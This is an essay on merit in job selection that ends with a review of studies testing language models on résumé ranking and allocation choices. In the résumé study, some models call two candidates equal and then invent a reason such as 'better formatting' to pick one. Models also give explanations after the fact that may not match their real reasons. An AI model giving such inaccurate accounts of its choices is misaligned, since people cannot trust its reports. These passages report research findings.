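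A job can't be divided in proportion to merit, as a sum of money can. In a 2026 interview on The Inequality Podcast, Mulligan said that income should be proportional to contribution, but that a job should go to whoever has the most merit. Aristotle's formula of proportional equality doesn't support the second claim, so always choosing the top applicant needs some further argument. If a model scores Daniel at 82 and Maria at 81, their proportional shares of a sum of money would be about 50.3 and 49.7 per cent, but Daniel would get the whole job. A lottery weighted by merit would be closer to Aristotle's formula.

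Desert is what a person ought morally to receive because of something about them. Suppose the rules of a race give blonde runners a ten-second head start, and a blonde narrowly beats a brunette. The rules entitle the blonde to the medal, but the brunette ran faster and deserves it. Mulligan treats merit as the basis on which people deserve jobs and pay. The political theorist Jahel Queralt separates merit from desert. In The Inequality Podcast's *Jahel Queralt Transcript* (2026), she says jobs should go to the most competent because this serves everyone else, and that it has "nothing to do with moral desert". Philosophers don't agree on how to use the words "merit" and "desert", and at least two define them in opposite ways.

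Effort is part of some definitions of merit, but in hiring it matters only if it makes someone better at the work. The sociologist Michael Young, whose 1958 satire popularised the word "meritocracy", had his narrator define merit as intelligence plus effort. Brouwer (2025), in *Meritocracy*, agrees that people must act on their talents to have merit. But a trainee whose hands are still unsteady after ten years of practice has less merit as a surgeon than a quick learner with steady hands, though the trainee may deserve praise for persisting.

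Good results are evidence of merit, but they can mislead. A physicist might hold a Nobel Prize because he stole the research. This matters for language models because they have only the evidence to go on. If Daniel spent his eight years repeating one simple task while Maria spent her six on harder ones, Daniel would be the weaker applicant despite his longer record.

### Daryl and John

Results can also be a misleading measure of merit because of other people's prejudice. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daryl and John apply for a job at a widget factory. Daryl is more skilled, faster, more careful and more collegial than John. But the factory is full of racists who dislike people of Daryl's race, so he would make fewer widgets than John.

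Suppose Daryl would make 12 widgets an hour among decent colleagues and John would make 10, but his co-workers' hostility would reduce Daryl's output to 8. Hiring John would then give the factory two more widgets an hour. Daryl still has more merit, because his co-workers' attitudes have not changed his skill. A manager who cares only about output can choose John without contradiction, but should admit to passing over the better applicant.

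Mulligan (2018) argues in *Justice and the Meritocratic State* that the firm should hire Daryl whatever the cost. He points out that the cost falls largely on the racists themselves, as workers in a less profitable firm or as customers who pay higher prices. He accepts that some innocent colleagues will lose too, and compares them to the blameless employees of a firm that closes because it sold a harmful product. He adds that competition should eventually drive racist firms out, since their rivals can hire skilled people like Daryl for less. This is plausible when the racists are co-workers, but when they are customers, a rival that hired Daryl would lose the same sales.

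Ronald Dworkin changed his mind about whether race can be a merit. In 1985 he wrote that if black skin enables a doctor to do a particular medical job better, it is "by the same token 'merit' as well". By 2000 he argued that race, like height, is not a merit. He said a tall student may still contribute more to a university's basketball team, and a Black student may likewise contribute more to some of the university's other goals, "though for sadder reasons".

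On both of Dworkin's views, a university may consider race when doing so serves a legitimate goal. His later view drops only the claim that this is choosing by merit. The change matters little to him, but it matters a great deal to someone like Mulligan, who thinks people may be chosen only on merit. The later view is more convincing, because the earlier one seems to make John's race a merit at the widget factory.

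### When selectors should ignore other people's reactions

John's advantage is a reaction qualification, a feature that makes someone more effective only because of how other people respond to it. Employers can't ignore all such features. Friendliness, for example, is plainly a merit in a salesperson, because customers buy more from friendly people. It is less clear whether beauty is a merit in a salesperson, or whether being a woman is a merit in a gynaecologist when many patients would prefer a woman.

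In *Merit and Reaction Qualifications*, Wisniewska (2024) compares two cases. In Race, a shoe shop owner who isn't prejudiced hires a white applicant over a Black one because most of her customers are prejudiced. In Looks, a record label signs the more conventionally attractive of two equally talented singers because it expects her to earn more.

Many philosophers say that selectors should ignore a reaction if there are strong moral reasons against counting it. Andrew Mason lists several. The people reacting may be to blame for failing to see some applicants as equals, or their reaction may express something objectionable even if they are not to blame. Counting the reaction may also give some applicants' interests too little weight, worsen an existing unfair disadvantage or contribute to violating someone's rights. By Mason's standards, counting these reactions would probably be wrong in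 Looks as well as Race, because standards of beauty burden women more than men.

Wisniewska thinks this overlooks a difference. The less attractive singer is rejected by an unjust standard, but attractiveness is part of an entertainer's job as most people understand it. Being white is not part of a shoe salesperson's job, even if it sells more shoes. A skilled blackmailer might also sell a lot of shoes, but nobody would call blackmail a merit in a salesperson.

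She proposes two tests that a reaction qualification must pass to count as merit. The transparency test requires that applicants could expect selectors to consider the feature, given widely held ideas of what the job involves. A hospital that judged nurses on their JavaScript skills would fail it. The non-discrimination test requires that considering the feature not violate the community's norms against discrimination, either openly or through a proxy. If everyone expected shoe sellers to be white, race would pass the first test but fail the second. Good looks pass both, unless the label's idea of beauty is itself racial. Daryl's case fails both, so his employer should ignore his co-workers' reactions.

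Wisniewska's tests produce sensible results in clear cases, but transparency seems weaker than she suggests. She values it because it lets people prepare, yet a singer can do little more to prepare for a standard of beauty than Daryl can to prepare for racism. The non-discrimination test depends on a community's existing norms. Wisniewska accepts that it doesn't settle the question of body size and can't be applied to a society without such norms.

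Queralt thinks a Black doctor may be the best candidate to serve a Black community, even if a white applicant has a better academic record. Patients there may speak more openly to a Black doctor, and a doctor can't treat patients well if they hide their symptoms. She is less sure about victims of domestic violence who ask for a female psychologist, and warns that selectors must not legitimise discriminatory preferences. American law would treat the two cases differently because it lets employers defend a requirement about sex as a genuine need of the job, but not one about race.

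To avoid this problem, Mulligan suggests that a university may look for teachers who can reach many kinds of student, as long as it assesses that ability and accepts whatever racial make-up results. A clinic could likewise assess whether doctors have patients' trust, so that a white doctor who had earned it could compete. But if patients trusted doctors purely by race, assessing trust would amount to selecting by race. The clinic would then have to ask why the patients felt that way, and fear based on past mistreatment is a better reason than contempt.

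### Four arguments for choosing by merit

Defenders of merit appeal to what applicants deserve, efficiency, respect for applicants, and a duty to the people a job serves. In his argument from desert, David Miller holds that people deserve pay in proportion to their contributions, and that hiring by merit generally matches pay to contributions most closely. A better applicant who is turned down therefore loses the chance to earn what her work would be worth.

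This argument assumes that pay follows contribution. Mulligan thinks that in the United States it often doesn't, because many high incomes include payments unrelated to contribution, as when executives gain control over their own salaries. If he is right, hiring the best applicant as chief executive may mean paying her far more than she deserves, and Miller's argument is weakest for the best-paid jobs.

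Mulligan himself argues from desert that a job must go to someone because of facts about that person that fit the job. He compares hiring a weaker applicant because diversity improves other people's work to punishing someone for another person's crime. When a sceptic asks why fit matters, Mulligan answers that this "simply is our concept of justice and desert". He supports the concept with cases such as the 2003 promotion exam for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. The city refused to certify the results because no Black candidates were eligible for promotion, and the white and Hispanic firefighters who had done well sued and won in the Supreme Court. Mulligan notes that supporters of the city's decision also appealed to merit, calling the questions outdated or irrelevant to firefighting.

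The New Haven case shows how widely people accept merit, but they may not accept it because they think the best candidates deserve to be chosen. Someone might want the best firefighters promoted simply because lives depend on them. That is closer to an argument from efficiency, which many economists use to defend merit but which also has limits.

Norman Daniels imagined Jack and Jill, who both want job A more than job B. Jill is better than Jack at both. Suppose she would produce 10 units in A or 9 in B, while he would produce 8 in A or 3 in B. Putting Jill in A and Jack in B yields 13 units, and swapping them yields 17. Efficiency therefore favours giving A to Jack, although Jill is better at it. At the widget factory, efficiency favours John. So efficiency supports choosing by merit as a rule of thumb, but not when one appointment affects other jobs or other people's behaviour.

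George Sher argues that selecting on merit shows respect for applicants. When selectors look only at applicants' ability to do the work, they treat them as people "whose purposeful acts can make a difference in the world". Mulligan illustrates this with Rose, who gave up travel, hobbies and perhaps relationships to become the best philosopher she could. She then loses a post to Billy, who made no such sacrifices but has the right connections. The argument assumes that merits come from choices, which is truer of Rose's years of study than of any natural quickness she has. Mulligan also exaggerates when he says that under a merit system people's success is in their own hands, since Rose could do everything right and still lose to someone more gifted. A more modest version of the argument is easier to defend. If selectors say they will judge people on relevant qualities, people will shape their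 lives accordingly, and selectors wrong them by then deciding on something else.

Queralt bases her defence on the interests of the people a job serves, such as patients who want the best surgeon and pupils who want the best teacher. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meritocracy*, Goldman holds that society has a right to the better service that merit brings, and that the best applicant deserves the job partly for that reason. Michael Walzer also starts from the interests of the people served, but concludes that they may fill an office more or less as they please because it belongs to them. Mulligan replies that a college has duties to its students even though they do not own its posts.

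The argument from service rests on the assumption that differences in merit matter to the people served, which is plausible for surgeons. Mulligan concedes that many applicants for postal jobs may be equally good. He would break a tie by choosing someone who had volunteered in a soup kitchen over someone who had spent the summer on the beach, but drawing lots would serve postal customers just as well.

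The argument from service is the most secure of the four where bad work does serious damage, partly because it would still hold even if nobody deserved their talents. But under this argument, a bad choice wrongs the patients or pupils, so the rejected applicant has no complaint of her own. The argument from respect explains her complaint better. Together, the two arguments give good grounds for choosing surgeons by merit, but much weaker grounds for preferring an applicant who scored 82 to one who scored 81 for a job that both would do well.

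### Formal and fair equality of opportunity

A common objection to merit is that people have unequal chances to acquire it. Bernard Williams described a society that lets anyone compete to become a warrior, but where only warriors' children get enough food and training to win. This society has formal equality of opportunity, because positions are open to all and go to the best qualified. It lacks the fair equality of opportunity that John Rawls defended, which requires that people with equal talent and willingness to use it have equal chances to become qualified.

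Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, apply this distinction to automated decisions. They argue that even formal equality requires a selection test to be equally accurate for different groups, as well as hiding people's race or sex. If some students can afford to prepare for a university entrance exam and others can't, the scores will overstate the potential of the first group and understate that of the second, and ranking students by score will reward money as well as ability.

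Even with accurate tests, formal equality leaves two problems. People turn their privileges into real qualifications before a competition, and the winners then get training and experience that help them win again. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* gives the example of an investment bank that denies women the opportunities it gives to men and then holds a fair contest for a senior post. The men win because they now have better records, and the contest hides the original discrimination. Elizabeth Anderson calls this "discrimination laundering". If a trade's past exclusion of women explains why Maria has two years less experience than Daniel, ranking them by experience would hide that exclusion in the same way.

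Mulligan thinks anyone who defends merit on grounds of desert must also accept fair equality of opportunity. A runner who wins because someone hobbled the others does not deserve the medal. If people ought to get the jobs they deserve, and can deserve them only when opportunities are equal, then society ought to make opportunities equal. He would tax inheritances heavily and give all children roughly equal education and health care.

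Queralt reaches a similar conclusion without relying on desert. A society that keeps poor children or women out of training wastes talent, and its patients have fewer good surgeons to choose from. She adds that if the winners in one generation can buy every advantage for their children, the next generation will not have a merit system. Two recent articles suggest that it has become common to combine merit with equality of opportunity. *Meritocracy* (2026), subtitled "A Qualified Defense", defines meritocracy by hiring on merit, equality of opportunity and fair reward. *The Limits of Meritocracy in a Racially Divided Society* (2026) uses the term "thin meritocracy" for a view that considers only fairness at the point of selection.

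Whether a defender of merit is committed to fair equality of opportunity still depends on why they value merit. Someone who values it only for its efficiency has a reason to pay for training talented children only until the cost exceeds the gain. Someone who appeals to desert has to go further, and it is hard to see how someone who appeals to respect could be satisfied with contests that most people never had a chance to prepare for.

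Formal and fair equality can conflict when someone has to choose now. Mulligan imagines that the Black firefighters in New Haven did worse on the promotion exam because the city had given them extra duties while their white colleagues studied. He says that the white firefighters would then have more merit but would not deserve the promotions. The city could give everyone time to study and hold the exam again, but Maria is years into her career and nobody can offer her a similar remedy. According to Brouwer, most defenders of merit would have the state equalise opportunities for children but not for adults, which does nothing for adults who have already missed out. Mulligan opposes most preferential hiring, but his own example shows why a person in Maria's position might not accept that the candidate with the best record should be chosen.

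### Unearned talent

Fair equality of opportunity removes the advantages of being born into a rich family but not those of being born with talent. Rawls argued that nobody deserves their natural talents either, so nobody deserves what those talents bring. Most defenders of merit reply that it is fair for luck in natural talent to affect people's prospects, but not luck in social background. This distinction is hard to defend if the objection is to luck itself, because people don't choose their genes or their families.

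Queralt gives a better reply by dropping the claim that winners deserve their rewards. A surgeon with steady hands saves patients whether or not she earned her steadiness, and how much to pay her is a separate question. Spain selects its judges through difficult exams, and the law sets their salaries without reference to the market. Chief executives in Norway and the United States could be chosen equally strictly on merit and still earn very different multiples of an ordinary wage. Rawls's objection is therefore much stronger against the belief that high scorers deserve high incomes than against giving them the jobs.

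Michael Sandel complains that merit systems humiliate people who do badly by implying that they have only themselves to blame. Separating posts from rewards also helps answer this complaint, because a low ranking for a job shows, at most, that someone else would do it better.

### Measures that favour the people who designed them

Wisniewska lists Iris Marion Young among the sceptics about selection by merit. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), Young argued that choosing by merit requires a measure of performance that does not depend on the evaluators' values or culture, and that most jobs have no such measure. Managers and professionals do many different things, use wide discretion and work with others, so nobody can isolate exactly what each contributes. Evaluators instead judge character, style and fit, which tends to favour people like themselves. She concluded that deciding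 what counts as a qualification is a political act, and that the people affected should have a say in it.

*Stratification by Design*, a recent sociological article, supports part of this. It argues that unequal results are built into how merit systems operate and that elites use them to stay dominant. In academic hiring, for example, Val Burris, whose research Mulligan cites, found that prestigious departments hire mostly from one another, far more than differences in research output could justify, even though the prestige of a candidate's department has little independent effect on later productivity.

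Mulligan draws the opposite lesson from such cases. He argues that people who object to a biased measure usually want a better one, so they are really asking for merit. This is a good answer to complaints about prestige or an outdated exam, where critics can point to something more relevant, such as published work or skill at fighting fires. But it doesn't answer Young's deeper claim that for many jobs no neutral measure exists.

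Mulligan's rule for defining merit helps a little by limiting selectors to characteristics that every reasonable person familiar with the job accepts as relevant. The rule would have stopped schools from rejecting gay teachers for their sexuality when reasonable people disagreed about whether it mattered. But it lets selectors weight the accepted characteristics as they like. Mulligan says a department that hired only for the ability to win grants would be acting stupidly but not unjustly, because that ability is a merit in a professor.

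This freedom leaves room for Young's objection. Suppose one applicant for a teaching post scores 9 for research and 5 for teaching, and another scores 5 for research and 9 for teaching. If research counts for 60 per cent, the first wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If teaching counts for 60 per cent, the second wins by the same margin. If men in the field have had more time for research, a committee of men can favour men by giving research more weight, even if every criterion is relevant. Young's argument shows that selectors must justify their weights as well as their criteria. Merit isn't thereby meaningless, since no reasonable weighting would favour someone who can neither teach nor do research.

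### Employers' freedom

Libertarians deny that a private employer owes anyone a fair contest. They hold that owners may hire friends, relatives or members of a favoured race, as long as everyone enters the contract freely. Arif Khan and colleagues don't count this view as equality of opportunity, because it doesn't equalise anything.

Mulligan concedes that a retired man who opens a small music shop as a hobby does nothing unjust by employing his brother. If the shop grows into a chain with hundreds of employees, choosing a less qualified brother becomes an injustice, though a forgivable one. Mulligan admits that there is no exact point at which this changes, but he thinks size matters because a large firm is part of the economic life that everyone shares, and many people depend on how well it does. Libertarians would say that the man's right to choose doesn't shrink as his shop grows. But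 even someone who sympathises with them may hesitate when thousands of firms use the same hiring model, because they may all turn down an applicant who scores poorly, whereas an applicant whom one owner dislikes can go elsewhere.

### Where merit is the wrong standard

Suppose a celebrated violinist with a sprained wrist and an unemployed man with a heart attack arrive at a hospital together. The staff should treat the heart attack patient first, regardless of the violinist's achievements. Williams wrote that "the proper ground of distribution of medical care is ill health", and he thought this was a necessary truth about what medicine is.

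Robert Nozick replied that the purpose of an activity does not determine whom its practitioners must serve. The purpose of barbering is to cut hair, but a barber need not give priority to the people who most need a haircut. Nozick had a point about Williams's wording, but people stand to lose far more without emergency care than without a haircut. A society has strong reasons to provide a service that prevents death and serious injury, and to have it help whoever is in most danger first.

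Defenders of merit can accept this. In *Principles of Social Justice*, Miller applies desert to relationships in which people cooperate for their own ends, as they do at work, and applies need and equality elsewhere. Even Mulligan, who thinks justice is only about desert, doesn't think children should have to earn their health care.

People should have equal basic services and legal rights, whatever their merit. John Stuart Mill disagreed about voting, and proposed one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, and five or six for a lawyer or doctor. He offered no exact defence of these weights, and professionals may have biases that labourers lack. Harry Brighouse objects on the more basic ground that making equal influence available to everyone is part of respecting them as fellow citizens. Similar reasoning applies to clean water and to a fair trial, where someone who argues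 badly is still entitled to a hearing.

### Models that triage patients, answer users and rank applicants

A model that triages patients should order them by how urgent and severe their conditions are. It may also need to consider whether treatment would help, which goes beyond need alone but is not a judgment of merit. Adding a prize or a prison sentence to a patient's notes should not change the order. A hospital might still vaccinate its nurses early in an epidemic, but only because healthy nurses can care for others. This reason depends on their future usefulness, so it would not apply to a retired nurse, however distinguished.

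A model should help all users with equal care. A tenant who writes clumsily about an eviction needs correct information as much as one who writes well. If a user asks the model to grade an essay, the essay's merit determines the mark, but the model should take the same care in marking every student's work. One conversation may therefore involve both merit and equal care, and an evaluator has to know which part of the output each standard applies to.

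Merit is a reasonable default for ranking applicants, but employers often ask models for something else, such as predicted output. If a factory's records show that workers of Daryl's race produce less there, a model that predicts output from those records may rank John first, and its prediction may be accurate. The ranking is still biased under the standard of merit, because it counts racists' hostility toward Daryl against him. The same can happen with predictions of sales, customer ratings or how long someone will stay. An employer who wants to rank applicants by merit should describe the tasks, choose and justify the weights in advance, and ask the model to assess each applicant's ability to do the work.

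A model must rely on indirect evidence of that ability, and Mulligan gives two rules for using it. Selectors should prefer more accurate evidence and give each piece no more weight than its accuracy justifies. They should also ignore indirect evidence when they can judge the quality itself. If everyone can see that one bodybuilder has the better physique, it makes no difference that his rival trains at a gym with better bodybuilders on average. Similarly, a model that can read an applicant's code has little reason to consider which university she attended. A criminal record should count only if it is evidence of how she would do this particular job.

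If tests show that a model scores women three points below men of equal ability, adding three points to women's scores is consistent with choosing by merit. Mulligan accepts such corrections when they cancel a real bias, though the employer needs good evidence of its size. But if the two years Maria never had a chance to work would have made her better at the job, she is less qualified than Daniel today. An employer who raises her score to make up for those years, and so prefers her, is acting on fair equality of opportunity or on repair for past exclusion rather than on merit.

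## Testing whether language models choose the better qualified

To test whether a model chooses by merit, an evaluator gives it a stronger and a weaker applicant and checks which one it picks. The evaluator needs an exact rule that a model can break, and also has to know which applicant is stronger, which is much harder.

### A rule against favouring the less qualified

Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, proposed that it is unfair to favour one person over another who is at least as well qualified. Computer scientists call this standard meritocratic fairness. In the original setting, a lender repeatedly chooses one of several loan applicants, each from a different population, and learns only whether the chosen applicant repays. An applicant's quality, q, is the reward the lender can expect, such as the chance of repayment, and p is the applicant's chance of selection.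 In every round, for every pair of applicants i and j, the rule allows pᵢ > pⱼ only if qᵢ > qⱼ. Because luck affects what the lender learns, the lender has to obey the rule with high probability rather than certainty.

Equally good applicants must therefore have equal chances. Unequal applicants may also have equal chances, since a coin flip between a good applicant and a bad one favours neither. The rule does not require equal results for groups. If people from one population repay less often on average, they may receive fewer loans, but the lender may not pass over a member of that population for someone less creditworthy.

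A lender that already knows every applicant's quality loses nothing by following the rule, because the rule always allows the most profitable choice. A lender that is still learning does lose something, because it must give everyone equal chances until the evidence separates them, when it would normally concentrate on the applicants who look most promising. Joseph and colleagues proved that, with k types of applicant, the time the lender needs to start choosing well grows with k³ under the rule, compared with k without it. Doubling the number of types therefore multiplies the learning time by eight instead of two.

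The rule's weak point is its reliance on someone to supply a measure of qualification. Here the measure is the lender's own reward. At the widget factory, it would be the number of widgets each worker makes, and the rule would forbid the factory to favour Daryl, whose racist co-workers hold down his output. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016) shows that an algorithm can obey the rule without knowing anyone's group, but this wouldn't help Daryl, because his output figures already reflect the hostility. Later versions of the rule, which *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) surveys, count long-term reward instead of immediate reward. They could favour a recruit who starts slowly but overtakes the others within a year, but they wouldn't help Daryl if the hostility lasted.

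### When nobody knows who is better

Selectors rarely know an applicant's merit. They use grades, references and interviews to estimate how likely one applicant is to be better than another. Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, argue that a fair ranking should reflect these probabilities. Suppose A has a 60% chance of being the better candidate and B has a 40% chance. An employer who always ranks A first gives B no chance of first place. Under their standard, a fair lottery would rank B first 40% of the time.

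For longer lists, under the rule, each applicant's chance of a place in the top k must be at least the probability that they belong there. A computer can achieve this by randomly drawing a possible level of merit for each applicant from the range the evidence supports, then ranking applicants by the draws. A weaker version multiplies the required chance by a number between 0 and 1. At 0.5, B would have to come first at least 20% of the time.

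An employer who always picks A gets the better candidate 60% of the time. With the lottery, this falls to 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), but B's chance of getting the job rises from zero to 40%. This seems a reasonable exchange for a job that both would do well, like the one where the applicants scored 82 and 81.

The rule looks less reasonable when a mistake would be serious, because it considers only who is better and not by how much. Singh and colleagues imagine a job portal that knows of one good candidate from the majority group. It also knows that one of the minority candidates is very slightly better and the others are useless, but it doesn't know which one is better. If there are ten minority candidates, the fair lottery gives each a 10% chance and the majority candidate none, so the portal recommends someone useless nine times out of ten. Singh and colleagues count it in the rule's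 favour that this gives the portal a strong incentive to identify the good minority candidate, while an unrestricted portal would have almost none. The incentive is real, but if the employer were a hospital, its patients would suffer until the portal identified that candidate.

Singh and colleagues accept that lotteries feel more natural for repeated, minor decisions. When two equal candidates compete for one job, a coin flip gives them the same chance beforehand but still leaves one without the job, and outsiders can't easily check that the employer flipped it. They reply that choosing a grade average of 3.91 over one of 3.90 is also practically random, but easier to defend. Lotteries have another advantage when many employers use the same model, because an applicant who narrowly loses at one firm could still win at another.

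Singh and colleagues tried their method at a computer science conference in 2020 by adjusting the paper recommendations shown to half of the system's users. They found that a high level of fairness made the recommendations only slightly less useful. This is encouraging for recommendations, but it may not apply to choices such as appointing a surgeon, where a mistake matters far more than overlooking a good paper.

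### Résumé pairs with a known answer

Both rules assume that someone can measure or estimate merit. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of the difficulty by using candidates written so that their relative merit is known. One candidate is better than another if she has all the other's relevant qualifications and at least one more. Two candidates are equal if their relevant qualifications are the same. These definitions don't require anyone to decide whether, for example, research counts for more than teaching.

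The researchers collected 186 job advertisements, mostly from technology companies, and used language models to divide each into required and preferred qualifications. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write a basic résumé with exactly the required qualifications. They added one, two or three preferred qualifications to make a stronger candidate, and removed the same number of required ones to make a weaker candidate. For equal pairs, they reworded the same résumé and added signs of race and sex. The main tests used 6,809 pairs. Nine models compared the résumés and could decline to choose.

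When one candidate had three more qualifications than the other, five of the nine models chose correctly at least 95% of the time. Accuracy was lower when the difference was only one qualification. Claude Sonnet 4 was then right in 87% of the pairs that Claude had written and 93% of those that Gemini had written. The figures for GPT-5 were 83% and 90%, and for GPT-4o Mini 50% and 59%. Applicants for competitive jobs may often be this close. Developers have released several generations of models since the study, and because its larger and newer models generally did better, current ones may well make fewer mistakes.

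These scores count declining to choose as a mistake, so models with similar scores can differ in how often they pick the weaker candidate. On résumés for software engineers, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B scored about equally poorly, getting 74% and 72% of pairs right, but the smaller model picked the weaker candidate in about 14% of pairs and the larger one in only about 2%. They declined to choose in the rest. Under the rule of Joseph and colleagues, declining and then flipping a coin is never unfair, so the larger model comes much closer to meeting the rule. For the typical model in the study, 93% of mistakes were cases where it declined to choose. An employer would have to review those pairs by hand, but they would not cause a better candidate to lose her place to a worse one.

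When the two candidates were equally qualified, the correct answer was to decline to choose. For software engineers, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 99% of the time, GPT-5 98% and Claude Sonnet 4 95%, compared with 37% for Gemma 3 12B and 18% for Llama 3.1 8B. Some models described the candidates as equal and then gave a false reason for choosing one, such as "better formatting" when the résumés looked alike.

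The wording of the instructions also affects the results. When a person rephrased them, Gemma declined to choose in 89% of equal pairs, up from 37%, but its accuracy on unequal pairs fell from 96% to 69%. The new wording seems to have made Gemma decline more often in general rather than recognise equality better. Castleman and colleagues describe their results as similar across wordings, which is true of most models' accuracy but not of how often some models decline.

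### Which candidates models favour in a tie

When equal résumés mentioned race or sex openly, for example through an award from a professional association, models wrongly chose white men 14% of the time, white women 22%, Black men 24% and Black women 25%. When only names hinted at race or sex, the rates ranged from 10% to 12%. When the researchers forced a choice, models picked white men least often overall, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups, and the gaps shrank or reversed for a German-speaking sales job.

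The results by race are less certain for software engineers. When models could decline to choose, the main text reports that they chose Black candidates more often than white ones, but an appendix reports the reverse. The appendix also gives the same figures for race as for sex, which suggests a copying error. The pattern is clearer for nurse practitioners. GPT-4o Mini chose the Black candidate in 42% of equally qualified pairs and the white candidate in 21%, and declined to choose in the rest.

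Castleman and colleagues suspect "over-alignment", meaning that training intended to remove bias has made signs of race and sex override qualifications. Testing this requires pairs in which one candidate is better qualified, because equal candidates have no extra qualification to override. In such pairs, the researchers found that mistakes benefited the groups at similar rates, from 39% for white men to 46% for Black women, counting refusals to choose. The preference therefore seems to matter mainly when candidates are equally qualified. It could still decide many outcomes if most of the leading applicants are nearly equal.

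Other evidence supports the suspicion about training. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) compares models of the same design before and after developers train them to follow instructions and human preferences. Demographic details have only a slight effect before this training and a much larger one after it, when the models favour women and Black candidates but penalise disabled ones. The penalty for disability shows that the training doesn't favour all disadvantaged groups.

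### Learning from hires in an invented city

A model that keeps a record of its past choices can also develop new preferences. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, had models play a hiring game that psychologists designed for people. The model advises the mayor of Toma City, whose residents come from four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, a job opens, such as lawyer, doctor, receptionist or janitor, and one person from each group applies. The model recommends one applicant and earns a point if that person fits the job. The model is not told that everyone has a 90% chance of fitting every job.

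Models still sorted the groups into different kinds of work, and did so more than human players had. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the researchers tested 15 models and that OpenAI's o3 sorted the groups most strongly. Newer and larger models generally did worse, although such models tend to do better on ordinary bias tests that ask one question at a time.

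The cause is that the model experiments too little. If it happens to recommend a Tufa lawyer first, the hire will probably succeed. That success is a reason to recommend another Tufa, but it provides no evidence about the other groups. The model loses no points by repeating its choice, because any sequence of choices earns 36 out of 40 on average. An employer who checked only whether the hires worked out would see nothing wrong. But the rule of Joseph and colleagues requires equal chances for equally good applicants, and the Aima, Reku and Weki may never get a chance to work as lawyers.

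The lottery of Singh and colleagues would keep trying the other groups. Suppose the model initially assigns equal probability to every success rate from 0 to 100% for each group. After one successful Tufa lawyer, the probability that the Tufa are the best group for the job rises from 25% to 40%, and each other group's falls to 20%. The lottery would therefore have a 40% chance of choosing a Tufa next time, while a model that always picks the leading group would be certain to choose one.

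Wu and colleagues also ran a version in which the groups did differ. Each had a 90% success rate in one type of job and 85%, 80% and 75% in the others. After 40 rounds, the two models they tested named the best group for a job only 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because 40 hires spread evenly over the 16 combinations of group and job type would give only two or three of each, too few to tell 90% from 85%. The models did no better with 80 rounds, but even that would allow only five hires of each combination.

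The models sorted applicants by group less when they had more information about them. In a version about resettling refugees, adding age and education brought most models close to random assignment between ethnic groups. Adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo helped less. This suggests the problem would be milder with full résumés, though Gemini and Claude still sorted people by group to some extent.

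Asking models to be fair had limited effect, but rewarding them for variety worked very well. The mayor offered a bonus of 1 point for the first person hired from each group in each type of job, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on. Almost every model except Gemini then spread the groups more evenly than random choice would. But the bonus doesn't depend on merit, and Wu and colleagues note that if groups really do have different success rates, for example because of unequal education, enforcing diversity can reduce the number of successful hires.

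### Need and academic status

When nobody has told a model what to reward, its choices show what it treats as a good reason. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor whom researchers ask for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or a CV. In a pilot with one request at a time, every model agreed to every request. AlDahoul and colleagues then made the models choose between two requesters who differed only in country, one from the richer Global North and one from the Global South.

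Averaged over both orders of presentation, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the person from the South 86.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 80.5% and GPT-4o 74.8%. Two small models that can run on a laptop chose that person less than half the time, Llama 3.1 8B in 30.2% of cases and Gemma 3n in 14.9%. The order strongly affected some models' choices. Llama chose whoever came first in about three quarters of cases, so testing only one order would have been badly misleading.

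The large models responded mostly to national income. If the southern country was ten times richer, their odds of choosing its researcher were nine to ten times lower. When the two countries had equal incomes, the estimated chance of choosing the southerner was 60% for Gemini, 48% for Claude and 35% for GPT-4o. The small models preferred the North even at equal incomes.

In another experiment, the models chose among an undergraduate, a PhD candidate, a postdoctoral researcher and a tenured professor from the same country. GPT-4o chose the PhD candidate in all but one of 1,568 decisions, and Gemini did so more than 93% of the time for each kind of request. Claude usually chose the PhD candidate for articles, but chose the tenured professor 73% of the time when the request was for a CV. So seniority alone didn't determine the choice. In their explanations, the models cited a critical career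 stage when they chose PhD candidates, and reputation and accountability when they chose professors. But they gave these explanations after their answers, so the stated reasons may not be the real causes.

AlDahoul and colleagues say that choosing by need can be a defensible way to break a tie. That seems right when need is the only relevant difference, but a country's average income is poor evidence of one person's need. A researcher in Ethiopia may have generous funding, and one in the United States may have no library access. Claude declined to choose in 3.3% of cases, typically saying that a choice based solely on nationality would be discrimination. It declined more often when the northerner came first (5.7%) than when the southerner did (1.0%), so it did not apply this principle consistently. The best answer for an article is to send it to both people, as every model said in the pilot,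 because a professor can email the same file to each of them. The results matter more for scarce things, such as a place in a laboratory.

### Biased measures of merit

Instead of writing artificial résumés, researchers can compare a model's choices with an employer's past decisions or with how well the employer's hires performed, though past decisions may be discriminatory. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) mention a report that an Amazon recruiting tool had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". An article from MIT Sloan warns that rankings from such systems are harder to challenge than a manager's opinion because they appear neutral.

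Performance ratings can have the same fault. Suppose men and women do equally good work, but supervisors rate women 0.3 points lower on a five-point scale. A model that predicted the ratings perfectly would rank men above equally good women. It would pass any accuracy test based on the ratings, and would satisfy the rule of Joseph and colleagues if ratings were the reward. Collecting more ratings from the same supervisors would increase the model's confidence without correcting the bias. An evaluator would need another measure, such as scores from assessors who marked work samples without knowing who produced them.

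Employers also never learn how well the people they rejected would have done. If a firm has hired only women with outstanding records, its data contain little about how women with ordinary records perform. Castleman and colleagues cite a review which found that only one of 18 companies selling hiring assessments had published studies validating its models.

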